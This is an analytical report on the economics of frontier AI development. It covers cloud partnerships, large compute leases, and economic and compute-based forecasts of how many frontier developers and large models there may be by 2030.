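Investors without votes can still have influence. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, examined this issue when the alliances were simpler. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to provide information about their dealings with one another. A year later its staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, which covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

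The staff found that the cloud companies had obtained significant equity and, in some cases, a share of the developer's revenue. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on the investor's own cloud services, which returned it to the investor as sales. The contracts also gave the cloud companies rights of consultation, control and exclusivity that varied by partnership. Some of the companies also shared technical information.

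The FTC's staff described three risks to competition from these partnerships: other developers might find it harder to get computing and engineers, the partnered developers might find it harder to switch to another cloud, and the cloud companies might see sensitive information that their competitors could not. The staff did not conclude that the partnerships broke the law.

The risk of being tied to one cloud has shrunk since then. OpenAI now rents from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, among others. Anthropic has written software that divides its work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so it can switch suppliers more easily. But it told investors that the software took "years of significant investment", and a newcomer would have to make the same investment or accept a weaker bargaining position.

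Cloud companies still invest in AI developers that buy computing from them, and the amounts have grown. In April 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic, with an option to add up to $20 billion, and Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on up to 5 gigawatts of Amazon's computing, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Even if Amazon invests the full $25 billion, Anthropic has agreed to spend more than four times that amount with Amazon.

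Anthropic itself has warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might learn about its business in ways that "could inform their competitive strategies", and might serve their own computing needs first when capacity is short, Forlini reports. Even without voting rights, a supplier can hold back a developer that can't get a million chips elsewhere within a month.

These alliances have helped some developers reach the frontier but make it harder for others. Without them, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could have reached its present size, and the frontier would consist of a few divisions of very large companies. But each long contract reserves chips and power that a developer without such a partner could otherwise have rented.

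### Has xAI left the race?

The most surprising of these arrangements is between two direct competitors, Anthropic and xAI. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with more than 300 megawatts of capacity, as reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026). Colossus 1 contains about 300,000 H100-equivalents, around half of what xAI was using at the end of 2025. Later in May, Anthropic also rented part of the newer Colossus 2.

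Verdict reported that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower fees for the first two months, and that either company could end the agreement with 90 days' notice. That is $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on compute in all of 2025. If the fee covered only Colossus 1, it would be $5.70 an hour for each H100-equivalent. The actual price is lower because the fee also covers part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI still suspected that Anthropic was paying a large premium to get the chips immediately.

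The companies kept extending the arrangement, and by October Anthropic had signed deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that the deals cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Either company can still use the 90-day exit, but only after an initial period that ends in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other.

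SpaceX now depends on this business too. In the third quarter, $5.0 billion of its revenue came from a customer it calls only "Customer B", which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that SpaceX's whole AI division had revenue of $7.56 billion, including computing leased to Google and income from xAI's own Grok models. If Bloomberg is right, about two-thirds of SpaceX's AI revenue that quarter came from a competitor.

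SpaceX may still be a fifth frontier developer even though it rents out chips. Its position depends on how much computing it keeps for its own research. Google Cloud takes about half of Google's machine-learning compute, some of it for outside customers including Anthropic, and Google DeepMind still had one of the two largest fleets in the world.

After giving up Colossus 1, xAI would have had about 315,000 H100-equivalents left from its 2025 fleet. At 40% of peak speed, these could complete:

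- a run of 10^26 FLOP, the size that most Claude models of 2026 stayed below, in 9 days
- a run of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which is Vladimir Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next large model, in four and a half months

So xAI could still train a model of either size, but during the larger run it would have no chips left for experiments or users. SpaceX planned to enlarge Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. If it kept all of them for itself, it could finish the larger run in a month and use them for research for the rest of the year. But Anthropic rents part of that site too, and neither company has published how the chips are divided.

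SpaceX's investment suggests that it wants to remain able to train frontier models. Analysts expected it to spend about $70 billion on capital projects in 2026, some of it on rockets and satellites, and it has bought Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool. From early 2027 it could also take back the chips it rents out within three months, an option that developers who rent their computing capacity don't have. But it would give up as much as $37 billion a year in rent, and the longer it relies on that income, the harder it will be to choose its own models over its tenant's.

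Anthropic faces the opposite danger, that SpaceX could end the lease. PitchBook (2026) estimated that a sudden end to the original lease would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion in duplicate capacity, reorganisation and slower service. That is roughly 30% to 50% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter, so the loss would be painful but would not push it out of the frontier. The estimate predates the later contracts, so the loss would probably be larger now.

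xAI still counts for now because it has enough computing power to train at the frontier and an owner that can pay for more, though its place is the least certain of the five.

### Four ways of counting

The same companies give very different totals, depending on what one counts:

| What one counts | Total | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories with more than 500,000 H100-equivalents | 5 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI |
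| Laboratories whose parent company owns most of their hardware | 3 | Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI |
| Groups joined by shareholdings or large computing contracts | 1 | All five |
| Designers of the main AI chips they use | 4 | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD |

Counting laboratories gives five developers, each a separate organisation that decides what to train and when to release it. This is the usual meaning of "developer" in forecasts. Amazon and Google cannot outvote Anthropic's other shareholders on such decisions, and each laboratory competes with the rest for customers.

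Anthropic can pay for its research compute by itself, at least for a few years, but other companies have to bear the capital cost. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan. That would pay for more than three and a half years of compute at its third-quarter rate, even with no revenue, but it is only a sixth of what the company has promised to spend. Global Data Center Hub (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

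Counting alliances used to be a reasonable compromise between the two. In 2024, the companies could be grouped into a Microsoft alliance, an Amazon alliance and Google. Today Microsoft and Amazon both support OpenAI and Anthropic, Google has invested in Anthropic and rents computing power to Meta, and SpaceX leases computing power to both Anthropic and Google. Merging every pair of connected companies would produce a single group, which does not describe how they behave. A forecast of "two or three alliances" in 2030 therefore needs a rule for assigning a developer with several backers. The most sensible rule is probably to ask whether any single backer could force the developer to stop.

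By that test, OpenAI and Anthropic are more independent than they were in 2024, because each has several suppliers that could partly replace one another. OpenAI has relied mainly on Nvidia's chips but is adding others. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI will rent 457 megawatts of AMD capacity from the cloud company TensorWave for six years. Anthropic uses all four chip designs. But the suppliers still share many weak points. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the main processors for all four designs, so a failure there would hit all five developers at once, however many clouds they rent from. Almost all the fast memory these chips need comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and it makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI.

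If investors, lenders and cloud companies stopped supporting outside laboratories tomorrow, Google and Meta could keep training with the profits from their advertising. SpaceX would be in a weaker position, since analysts expect its debt to grow from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029. Anthropic could run its current chips for years but could not build the next generation of data centres. OpenAI, which had an adjusted loss of nearly $11 billion in one quarter, would have to cut its research first.

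## Why do forecasters expect only two or three developers to remain?

Frontier developers must pay for research before they can sell its results, and the more companies share the market, the less money each has for research. If they also keep raising their research budgets to outdo one another, even a very large market may support only a few of them. Most forecasts that few developers will remain rest on this reasoning, but few forecasters give a number. Dario Amodei gives the clearest one, "three, maybe four". Others count cloud companies or predict shares of the world's chips.

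### Amodei's three or four

In February 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he expected AI to resemble cloud computing, which has three or four large companies. Monopolies such as Facebook usually come from network effects, where each new user makes a service more useful to the others. Amodei thinks AI is shaped instead by high entry costs, which tend to leave a few firms. A newcomer might need $100 billion and skills that established companies have spent years acquiring. Its arrival would also push down profit margins, making the market less attractive to its investors.

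Amodei gains from this forecast because he runs one of the companies likely to survive. He made it while explaining how AI laboratories would become profitable, and he did not say when the number of developers would shrink.

Amodei was vaguer in 2024, when he told CNBC that few players could afford training at the largest scale. The same year Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, suggested to him that "not many people" could take part at such prices. Amodei replied that there would be different ways to make a business viable, according to ITPro's *$100 billion to build an AI model*.

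Amodei also offered Patel an argument against his own view. If AI models learn to build other AI models, the skills that protect today's developers could spread to everyone. But he thought this was far in the future and would remove established companies' advantages across the whole economy.

### Forecasts based on computing power

Vladimir Nesov's *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)* looked only one year ahead. Nesov counted five companies with frontier computing that were trying to build human-level AI: Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. For 2026, he was confident only about Google and OpenAI, and called the other three plausible.

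The reason was the rising price of a training system. Nesov put it at $5 billion to $7 billion in 2024, $7 billion to $11 billion in 2025 and $35 billion to $45 billion in 2026, when OpenAI's one-gigawatt campus in Abilene, Texas, would set the standard. A reply under the essay includes a suggested price of $500 billion for 2029–2030, along with doubt that anyone would build such a system without a major technical advance.

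All five companies kept competing, although xAI has since rented many of its chips to Anthropic. Nesov's threshold was also more than a single training run required, since most Claude models of 2026 needed only a small fraction of such a system. The $500 billion is a capital cost, which would add about $33 billion to the cost of a four-month run if written off over five years.

Romeo Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, predicted that the two or three largest developers would each use 15% to 20% of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2027. The forecast is a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress becomes extremely fast. Dean assumed for illustration that OpenAI would lead:

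| Developer | Share of world AI compute, end of 2024 | Forecast, end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% | 20% |
| Google's frontier work | 6% | 16% |
| xAI | 2% | 12% |
| Anthropic | 4% | 11% |
| Meta's frontier work | 4% | 6% |
| China's frontier work | 2% to 3% | 12% |

No developer disappears in this forecast. The five American developers' share of the world's compute grows from 21% to 65%, mostly because they crowd out other users of AI chips. China's companies merge their efforts into something close to a single national project, but because of government policy rather than a lack of money.

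So far the leading company's share of world compute has grown slightly faster than Dean expected. He forecast about 9% for the months around the end of 2025, and OpenAI probably had about 11%.

### Two laboratories with 80% of the chips

In May 2026 Epoch AI asked what would happen if OpenAI and Anthropic kept growing faster than the supply of chips. Suppose the two companies together use 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple their own each year, while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third every year:

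- after 2.5 years: 20% × (4/3)^2.5 ≈ 41%
- after 5 years: 20% × (4/3)^5 ≈ 84%, which Epoch AI rounds to about 80%
- after 5.6 years: 100%

Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration because two companies can't use more than all the chips in the world. Their growth must eventually slow to the growth rate of the world's supply. Four or five developers growing this fast would reach that limit sooner.

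Alternatively, chip makers and cloud companies could expand faster. Epoch AI calculates that if the leading laboratories already used most of the world's chips, increasing their computing power fourfold a year would require the whole industry to more than double its capital expenditure annually, even as chips get cheaper for the same performance. Just doubling it every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, or 7% to 8% of the world's current economic output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. In 2026, capital expenditure already took most of the operating profits of the cloud companies that were building the most.

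The slowdown could therefore come well before the two laboratories reach 80%. Progress would continue, because a constant yearly budget still adds chips, and newer chips do more computation for the same money.

Even if the projection came true, more than two developers might survive. The world would have 243 times as much AI computing power as it does today, and the 16% not held by the two leaders would be 38 times today's entire stock. A third developer that obtained all of it would have 37% as much as each leader. xAI was in a similar position at the end of 2025, with 36% of OpenAI's computing power. But the remaining chips would also have to serve every other user, so it would be hard for more than one or two rivals to keep up with the leaders' research.

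### Warnings that give no number of survivors

Several other well-known statements describe the present or count something else. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said in a 2024 talk at Stanford that there were only three frontier models and that the gap between them and the rest seemed to be growing. But he added that he changed his mind every six months, according to a transcript in Scraps from the Loft's *The Impact of AI Advancements*. He had invested heavily in smaller companies when he believed the gap was closing.

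Larry Ellison of Oracle said in September 2024 that a serious frontier developer would have to spend about $100 billion over the next few years to enter the field, according to Wccftech's *Oracle To Deploy A Supercluster Of 130,000 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Oracle rents computing to AI developers, so it benefits if they believe they need to spend that much.

Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, predicted in September 2025 that five or six cloud platforms would dominate the world, according to TechNode's *Alibaba pitches Qwen as Android of the AI era* (2025). Alibaba intends to be one of them (Zhang, 2025). But one platform can serve many developers, so Wu's figure isn't a forecast of how many developers will remain.

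The investment firm ARK warned in March 2026 that not every AI company would survive. Finviz's *Cathie Wood's ARK Warns Of AI Hunger Games* links the warning to the cost of frontier models but doesn't estimate how many companies will survive. Mistral, then a newcomer, wrote in a leaked 2023 memo that "an oligopoly is shaping up". tmychow's *The Intelligence Consolidation*, which cites the memo, notes that some venture capital firms have backed five or more AI laboratories. These investors may expect several to prosper, or they may not know which one will win, so their investments are weak evidence for any particular number.

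### What economists have said

Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can supply it more cheaply than several can. Training is expensive, but serving one more customer is cheap, so the average cost falls as a developer grows. One model can also do many kinds of work. They concluded that the market might end up with one or a few producers of leading models. When they wrote, GPT-4 had a clear technical lead.

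A year later that lead had gone. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, found that 16 laboratories had surpassed the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking in which users compare answers. Users would prefer OpenAI's best model to Google's only 55% of the time. xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding, which showed that a newcomer could catch up if its owner spent enough.

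Korinek and Vipra still expected rising costs to reduce the number of developers that a market of a given size could support. They thought rising costs had already contributed to the near-takeovers of three start-ups in 2024. Microsoft, for example, hired most of Inflection AI's staff in a deal that included a $650 million licence. But they did not estimate how many developers would remain, because the market was also growing and they could not tell whether costs or expected profits would grow faster.

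They also described how one developer could pull ahead of all the others. A developer with better internal models can use them to build the next generation sooner, which widens its lead. If progress doesn't become harder too quickly, the leader might eventually have the market to itself. The calculations below leave out this effect, so they may overstate how many developers can survive.

### How many developers can a market support?

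Cournot competition, a standard economic model, quantifies the argument. In this model, several developers sell the same product, each decides how much to offer, and the price settles at the level where customers buy everything. The model suits AI fairly well because developers must order computing capacity long before they know the demand. Amodei used the same idea in the Patel interview.

Suppose also that customers spend a fixed total of S per year on AI, so that if the price halves they buy twice as much. A developer's earnings then follow in four steps:

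- If all developers together sell a quantity Q, the price is S ÷ Q.
- Selling more brings in revenue but lowers the price on everything the developer sells. A developer with market share s therefore stops expanding when price × (1 − s) equals the running cost per unit.
- The rest of the price is its margin, so it keeps a fraction s of its revenue after running costs.
- Its revenue is S × s, so it earns S × s². With N equal developers, s is 1/N and each earns S ÷ N².

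Each developer must pay a yearly cost F out of these earnings to stay at the frontier. New companies enter as long as they can cover F, so the number of developers, N, settles where S ÷ N² = F, or N = √(S ÷ F).

In a market of $1 trillion a year, a cost of $100 billion each leaves room for three developers. Each would earn $111 billion before paying that cost, but a fourth would reduce everyone's earnings to $62.5 billion, which wouldn't cover it. If the cost were $10 billion, there would be room for ten. The number of developers grows only with the square root of the market's size because an extra competitor takes customers from the others and also lowers the margin on the customers they keep. The market therefore has to be four times as large to support twice as many developers.

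The model also helps explain why competition would not eliminate the developers' profits, a question Patel raised. If F were $70 billion, three developers would each make $41 billion after paying for research. Those profits could last because the number of developers must be a whole number, and a fourth would lose money by entering.

Amodei's own illustrative figures fit the model well. He described a company that spends $50 billion a year on training and earns $150 billion in revenue. Three such companies would form a $450 billion market, for which the model predicts √(450 ÷ 50) = 3 companies. But his profit margins are higher than the model's. His company spends another $50 billion on serving users, which leaves a margin of 67% before training costs, while the model predicts only 33% for three equal competitors. His forecast therefore depends on customers seeing real differences between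 the companies' AI systems.

### Which cost to use

The forecast changes enormously depending on which cost one uses for F:

| Cost used for F | Amount | Developers in a $1 trillion market |
|---|---|---|
| The largest training run in early 2030 | $2 billion to $26 billion | 6 to 22 |
| Anthropic's research compute at its late-2026 rate | About $20 billion a year | 7 |
| Five times that amount | $100 billion a year | 3 |
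| Hardware for a frontier run in early 2030, if past trends continue | About $400 billion | 1 |

Yearly research spending, including staff, is the right measure of cost, because the cost of one run leaves out the experiments behind it and the price of the hardware covers several years of use. If Ellison's $100 billion covers four years, it comes to $25 billion a year, which six developers could afford.

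A developer could quite possibly be spending $100 billion a year on research by 2030. Anthropic's research spending would pass that level in early 2029 if it doubled every year from its late-2026 rate.

The model predicts fewer developers than today's market has. The combined third-quarter revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is about $108 billion annualized. With F at $20 billion, a market of that size can support only two developers. Counting other companies' AI revenue would raise the predicted number somewhat, but the gap exists mainly because investors and parent companies are funding developers in a market they expect to become much larger.

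### Why a larger market may not help

With F fixed, as assumed so far, a growing market eventually makes room for more developers. The economist John Sutton showed why this may not happen. In his 1991 book *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, he compared 20 food and drink industries in six countries. Where companies sold much the same product and advertised little, as with salt and sugar, larger markets could support many more companies. In industries with heavy advertising, a few companies kept a large share of even the largest markets.

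Sutton's explanation was that companies choose how much to spend on advertising or research, and a larger market makes it worthwhile to spend more. He called this spending an endogenous sunk cost, "sunk" because companies can't recover it by leaving the market and "endogenous" because competition determines its size. In the simplest case, the sunk cost F is always 10% of the market size S. The number of developers is then √10, or about three, whether the market is worth $100 billion or $10 trillion.

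A fuller version shows what determines that percentage. Suppose customers choose the model that gives them the most value per dollar, and that research spending must rise by β% to make a model 1% more valuable. In a market with N equal developers, one that improves its model by 1% gains 1% of 2S(N − 1)² ÷ N³. The improvement costs β% of F. Developers keep spending until the gain and the cost are equal. Substituting S ÷ N² for F then gives:

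N + 1/N − 2 = β/2

The size of the market has dropped out. What matters is how quickly the returns to research diminish:

| Increase in a model's value from ten times the research spending | β | Number of developers |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold | 2 | 2.6 |
| 1.8-fold | 4 | 3.7 |
| 1.3-fold | 10 | 6.9 |

If customers will pay much more for a model built on a larger budget, developers keep outspending one another until only two or three can afford to continue. More developers remain if extra research adds little value, because they stop raising their budgets sooner.

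AI spending looks like a cost of this type. Anthropic chooses to spend far more on research than its training runs cost, largely to find better methods than its competitors, not because technology alone forces it to. When Amodei asked Patel whether $1 trillion a year of computing was much better than $300 billion, Patel answered that it was if a competitor was buying a trillion. Amodei accepted that there was some gain, but said that a company that bought too much computing a year too early would go bankrupt.

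Amodei's views on research are harder to reconcile with his forecast of three or four developers. He told Patel that returns to research diminish so strongly that raising its share of a developer's computing from 50% to 70% would improve the model very little. In Sutton's framework, that suggests more developers would survive. Both views can be right only if customers pay a lot for small improvements, which they might if, for example, a slightly better model can finish a day's programming without help and its competitor can't. The forecast of two or three developers depends more on customers' willingness to pay for such improvements than on the price of any training run.

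### Where the assumptions fail

Amodei argues that AI models differ from one another more than cloud services do, and that even within programming, Claude, GPT and Gemini are good at different kinds of work. Such differences let each developer keep some customers without matching its competitors' prices, so the market can support more developers. Habit also helps developers keep customers. In 2024 OpenAI had far more users and revenue than its competitors, even though its best model was only slightly ahead.

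Other evidence suggests that customers can switch easily. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) reports that several companies' technology departments avoid long commitments to one model. This helps challengers win customers but makes it harder for any developer to charge enough to pay for research. Korinek and Vipra thought that prices in 2024 barely covered the cost of running the models, close to what economists expect when companies with identical products compete on price. If prices stayed that low, no developer would recover the cost of research, and developers would leave the market until the survivors could raise prices.

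Freely downloadable models limit those increases. In *AI's three-body problem* (2026), Saurabh Gupta, an investor at DST Global, describes closed laboratories, downloadable models and application companies as three forces that constrain one another, none of which can determine the outcome alone. In the entry model, a good free alternative reduces S, the money available to the closed laboratories. If it took half of a $1 trillion market and F stayed at $100 billion, two developers would remain instead of three.

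Developers also differ in size, which usually reduces the number that can cover their costs. If a market has total sales S, a developer with share s earns S × s². In a $1 trillion market, it therefore needs 32% of sales to cover a cost of $100 billion. If three companies had 50%, 30% and 20%, they would earn $250 billion, $90 billion and $40 billion, and only the largest would cover that cost. The other two might still do well as businesses by cutting research and selling cheaper, slightly less advanced models, but they would no longer be frontier developers.

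Finally, the model assumes that each developer has to fund itself from AI sales, but Google and Meta also have advertising profits, and SpaceX earns rent from its chips. *The Warring States Period* suggests that SpaceX could use this rent for more training runs. Google's parent company, Alphabet, pays $920 million a month, and Anthropic's original contract brings in another $1.25 billion a month. Together, these early contracts come to $26 billion a year, more than the roughly $20 billion that Anthropic's research compute costs. But SpaceX has to pay for the chips out of this rent.

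Money from other businesses can keep an extra developer in the market, but it can also push out a rival without it. With four equal developers in the $1 trillion example, each would fall $37.5 billion a year short of covering its research costs. Google or Meta might accept that loss to protect its main business, but OpenAI and Anthropic would have to persuade investors to cover it, even if their models were just as good.

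## Why do some projections show hundreds of large models by 2030?

Rising costs may leave only a few developers at the frontier. Even so, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that developers will have trained more than 200 notable models with over 10^26 FLOP each by the start of 2030. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) expect that 103 to 306 foundation models (general-purpose models adaptable to many uses) will exceed 10^25 FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028.

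Both forecasts could come true even if the number of frontier developers falls. They are counts of models, and one developer can release many. They also include every model above a fixed compute threshold, which gets cheaper to reach every year while the largest training runs keep growing.

### Epoch AI's projection

Epoch AI works from its database of notable models, which covers models that set a record, cost a lot to train, attracted many users or citations, or mattered historically. It first estimates the largest training run of each future year from the price of the cluster, the computing speed that a dollar of hardware provides, and the length of the run. For early 2025 it started from a cluster worth about $3 billion, a price of $24,000 to $48,000 per H100 including servers and network, and a run of 100 days. At $36,000 per chip and 40% of peak speed, that gives:

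- $3 billion ÷ $36,000 ≈ 83,000 chips
- 83,000 × 0.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second × 8.6 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

The result is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok-3, the first model in the database above 10^26.

Epoch AI then estimates how much less compute the other models will use. From 2010 to 2024, a few models each year used nearly as much compute as the largest run, and many used far less. Epoch AI assumes roughly the same distribution for future years but adjusts the number of models that use more than 10% of the largest run's compute. For each year, it draws as many models from this adjusted distribution as the number of notable models it expects, then counts how many exceed the threshold.

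Three of the six inputs differ between its scenarios: the price of the largest cluster, the number of notable models per year, and the number of models near the largest run. The other three are the same in every scenario: the length of the largest run, the historical pattern of model sizes, and computing speed per dollar, which grows about 1.3-fold a year.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
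|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest run, 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models per year, 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models near the largest run, 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP, start of 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP, start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The median scenario continues past trends, including 4.6-fold yearly growth in the compute used for the largest training run. In the conservative scenario, progress disappoints and investment stops growing once developers finish the clusters already under construction, and only one or two developers keep spending at the frontier level. Even with so few frontier developers, the scenario projects 61 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030.

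The aggressive scenario would require about 700 gigawatts of power for training and up to $13 trillion of hardware, which Epoch AI considers plausible but unlikely. The median scenario would require about 50 gigawatts for training, half the power Epoch AI expects all AI to use in 2030. That also looks high, because developers now use most of their chips to run experiments and serve users. If that continues, the largest training runs will probably be smaller than the median scenario assumes.

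In the projection, 10^26 FLOP is an ordinary amount of compute for a notable model by 2030. The number of models above that threshold therefore depends less on the size of the largest runs than on how many models developers release and how they divide compute among them. The scenarios differ more at 10^28 FLOP, which the first model passes in 2027 in the aggressive scenario and in 2029 in the conservative one.

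### Kumar and Manning's forecast

Kumar and Manning published their forecast about a month before Epoch AI's. They project the total compute that developers will use for training, estimate the largest model's share, and distribute the rest among smaller models. Their 90% confidence intervals for the end of 2028 are 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 models above 10^26 FLOP.

Epoch AI's median count rises from 80 at the start of 2028 to 235 at the start of 2030, which puts it close to the top of Kumar and Manning's range at the end of 2028. The two forecasts agree fairly well, but they are not independent because both teams used Epoch AI's database.

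Kumar and Manning also forecast how many models each year will use at least a tenth of the training compute of the largest run to date. Their median forecast is only 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with almost no growth. Epoch AI's median scenario has even fewer, rising from about seven in 2025 to nine in 2028.

### Fixed and relative thresholds

A fixed threshold is a set amount of compute, such as 10^26 FLOP, while a relative threshold rises with the size of the largest training runs. Epoch AI uses both in its database. It calls a model "large-scale" if it was trained with at least 10^23 FLOP, and "frontier" if it was among the ten largest when it came out.

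Suppose the largest run becomes ten times bigger with each generation of models, which takes about 18 months at 4.6-fold growth a year. Each frontier developer trains one model per generation, using more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. Other organisations train ten models that are 10 to 100 times smaller than the largest, and 20 that are 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Meanwhile, two of the five frontier developers drop out:

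| Generation | Largest run (FLOP) | Frontier developers | New models above 10^26 FLOP | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^27 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 10^28 | 4 | 4 + 10 = 14 | 19 |
| 3 | 10^29 | 3 | 3 + 10 + 20 = 33 | 52 |

The number of models above 10^26 FLOP grows tenfold in three years, while the number of frontier developers falls from five to three. The total grows because the whole field has moved past that threshold, even though organisations outside the frontier still train the same number of models at the same distance behind the leaders. A relative threshold, set at a tenth of the largest run, would give five models, then four, then three.

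The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest training run also has a limit that doesn't depend on how much compute the world has. If the largest run uses 20% of all training compute, as it roughly does in Epoch AI's median scenario, a model must use at least 2% to be within a factor of ten. The remaining 80% is enough for at most 40 such models. Doubling the world's training compute doubles both the amount available and the amount each model needs, so the limit stays at 40 unless the largest run's share changes.

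Counting models above a fixed compute threshold shows how many organisations can afford a training run that was once at the frontier. By early 2030, a run of 10^26 FLOP may cost $100 million or less, while the largest run could cost billions. Large companies, governments and well-funded start-ups could afford the smaller run but still be unable to compete with the leaders.

The true number of models above 10^26 FLOP could be several times higher than the projected 235, because many models far behind the frontier never become notable. When Epoch AI made its projection, at least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them met its notability criteria.

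### From models to developers

Epoch AI did not forecast the number of developers, but named this as a priority for future work. Its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which ends in mid-2025, gives some idea of how the number of models relates to the number of developers. It includes 33 models from 12 developers, an average of almost three each. OpenAI has eight, Google six and Anthropic five, while the other nine developers have one or two each.

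Far fewer developers on the same list pass a relative threshold. If the threshold is a tenth of Grok-3's compute, or 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the 2025 models with estimates above it came from xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Google almost certainly passed it too, but Epoch AI had no numerical estimate for its 2025 models. Counting Google, there were five frontier developers, compared with 12 that had passed the fixed threshold.

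The fixed count also never falls, because it is a running total. Inflection AI still has two models on the list, although Microsoft hired most of its staff in 2024. If all but one developer stopped training, the total would keep rising as that developer released new models.

With these cautions, the projected 235 models above 10^26 FLOP would come from roughly 85 developers if each had almost three models on average. If each had six, the average for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the models would come from fewer than 40 developers. Most of these developers would be far from the frontier, since by 2030 the largest training run could use about 1,000 times 10^26 FLOP.

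The number of models near the largest run is a better guide to the number of frontier developers. In its conservative scenario, Epoch AI expects three such models a year from one or two developers, or 1.5 to 3 models each. At the same ratio, the 11 models in the median scenario would come from four to seven developers in 2030. That range is close to today's five developers and only slightly above Amodei's "three, maybe four".

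However, the ratio depends on what counts as a new model. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. European Union guidelines treat a modified model as distinct if the modification took more than a third of the original training compute. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 with more training rather than a model trained from scratch. If so, the two would count as one large model or two, depending on the rule and the amount of extra training.

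### How well have the projections held up?

Epoch AI expected about ten models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. Nobody outside the companies can check these numbers properly. When Epoch AI's list ended, it included only two models estimated above 10^26 FLOP, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and Epoch AI labelled the second estimate speculative. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, found that almost none of the leading models of the past year have even a crude public estimate. Existing estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30.

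The method did reasonably well on older data. Using only data up to 2022, Epoch AI predicted the number of new models in 2024 with an average error of five models across the four highest thresholds it tested. With data up to 2019, the average error was 8.5 models. But the test relied on estimates of the compute used to train past models. Those estimates may be inaccurate for the most efficient developers, since Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP.

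When a developer reveals little about a model, Epoch AI often infers the model's training compute from its test scores. When the researchers checked this method on models whose compute they knew, their estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, they estimated 4.6 times the true amount. One would expect such an overestimate for an unusually efficient developer, because its model scores as well as a competitor's larger one. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

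Earlier evidence also suggested that Claude models were smaller than they seemed. Anthropic said in a statement, reproduced by the programmer Willison (2025), that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger. Nesov now thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably stayed below 10^26 FLOP, while Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 may have exceeded it. If so, Anthropic has only a few models above the threshold. A total of 30 by the start of 2027 would require an average of six from each of the five largest developers, so it now looks too high. The conservative scenario's ten may be closer.

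The effect on the 2030 projection depends on whether other developers' runs are also smaller than assumed. If all of them are four times smaller, matching Nesov's correction for the Opus 4 models, developers would reach each level of compute about a year later, given 4.6-fold annual growth. The projected number of models above 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2030 would then fall from 235 to roughly 150.

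The supply of chips also suggests that the largest training runs will grow more slowly. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). If the largest run grew 4.6-fold a year, its share of that capacity would increase fivefold in five years. Capacity growth may slow too, because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*).

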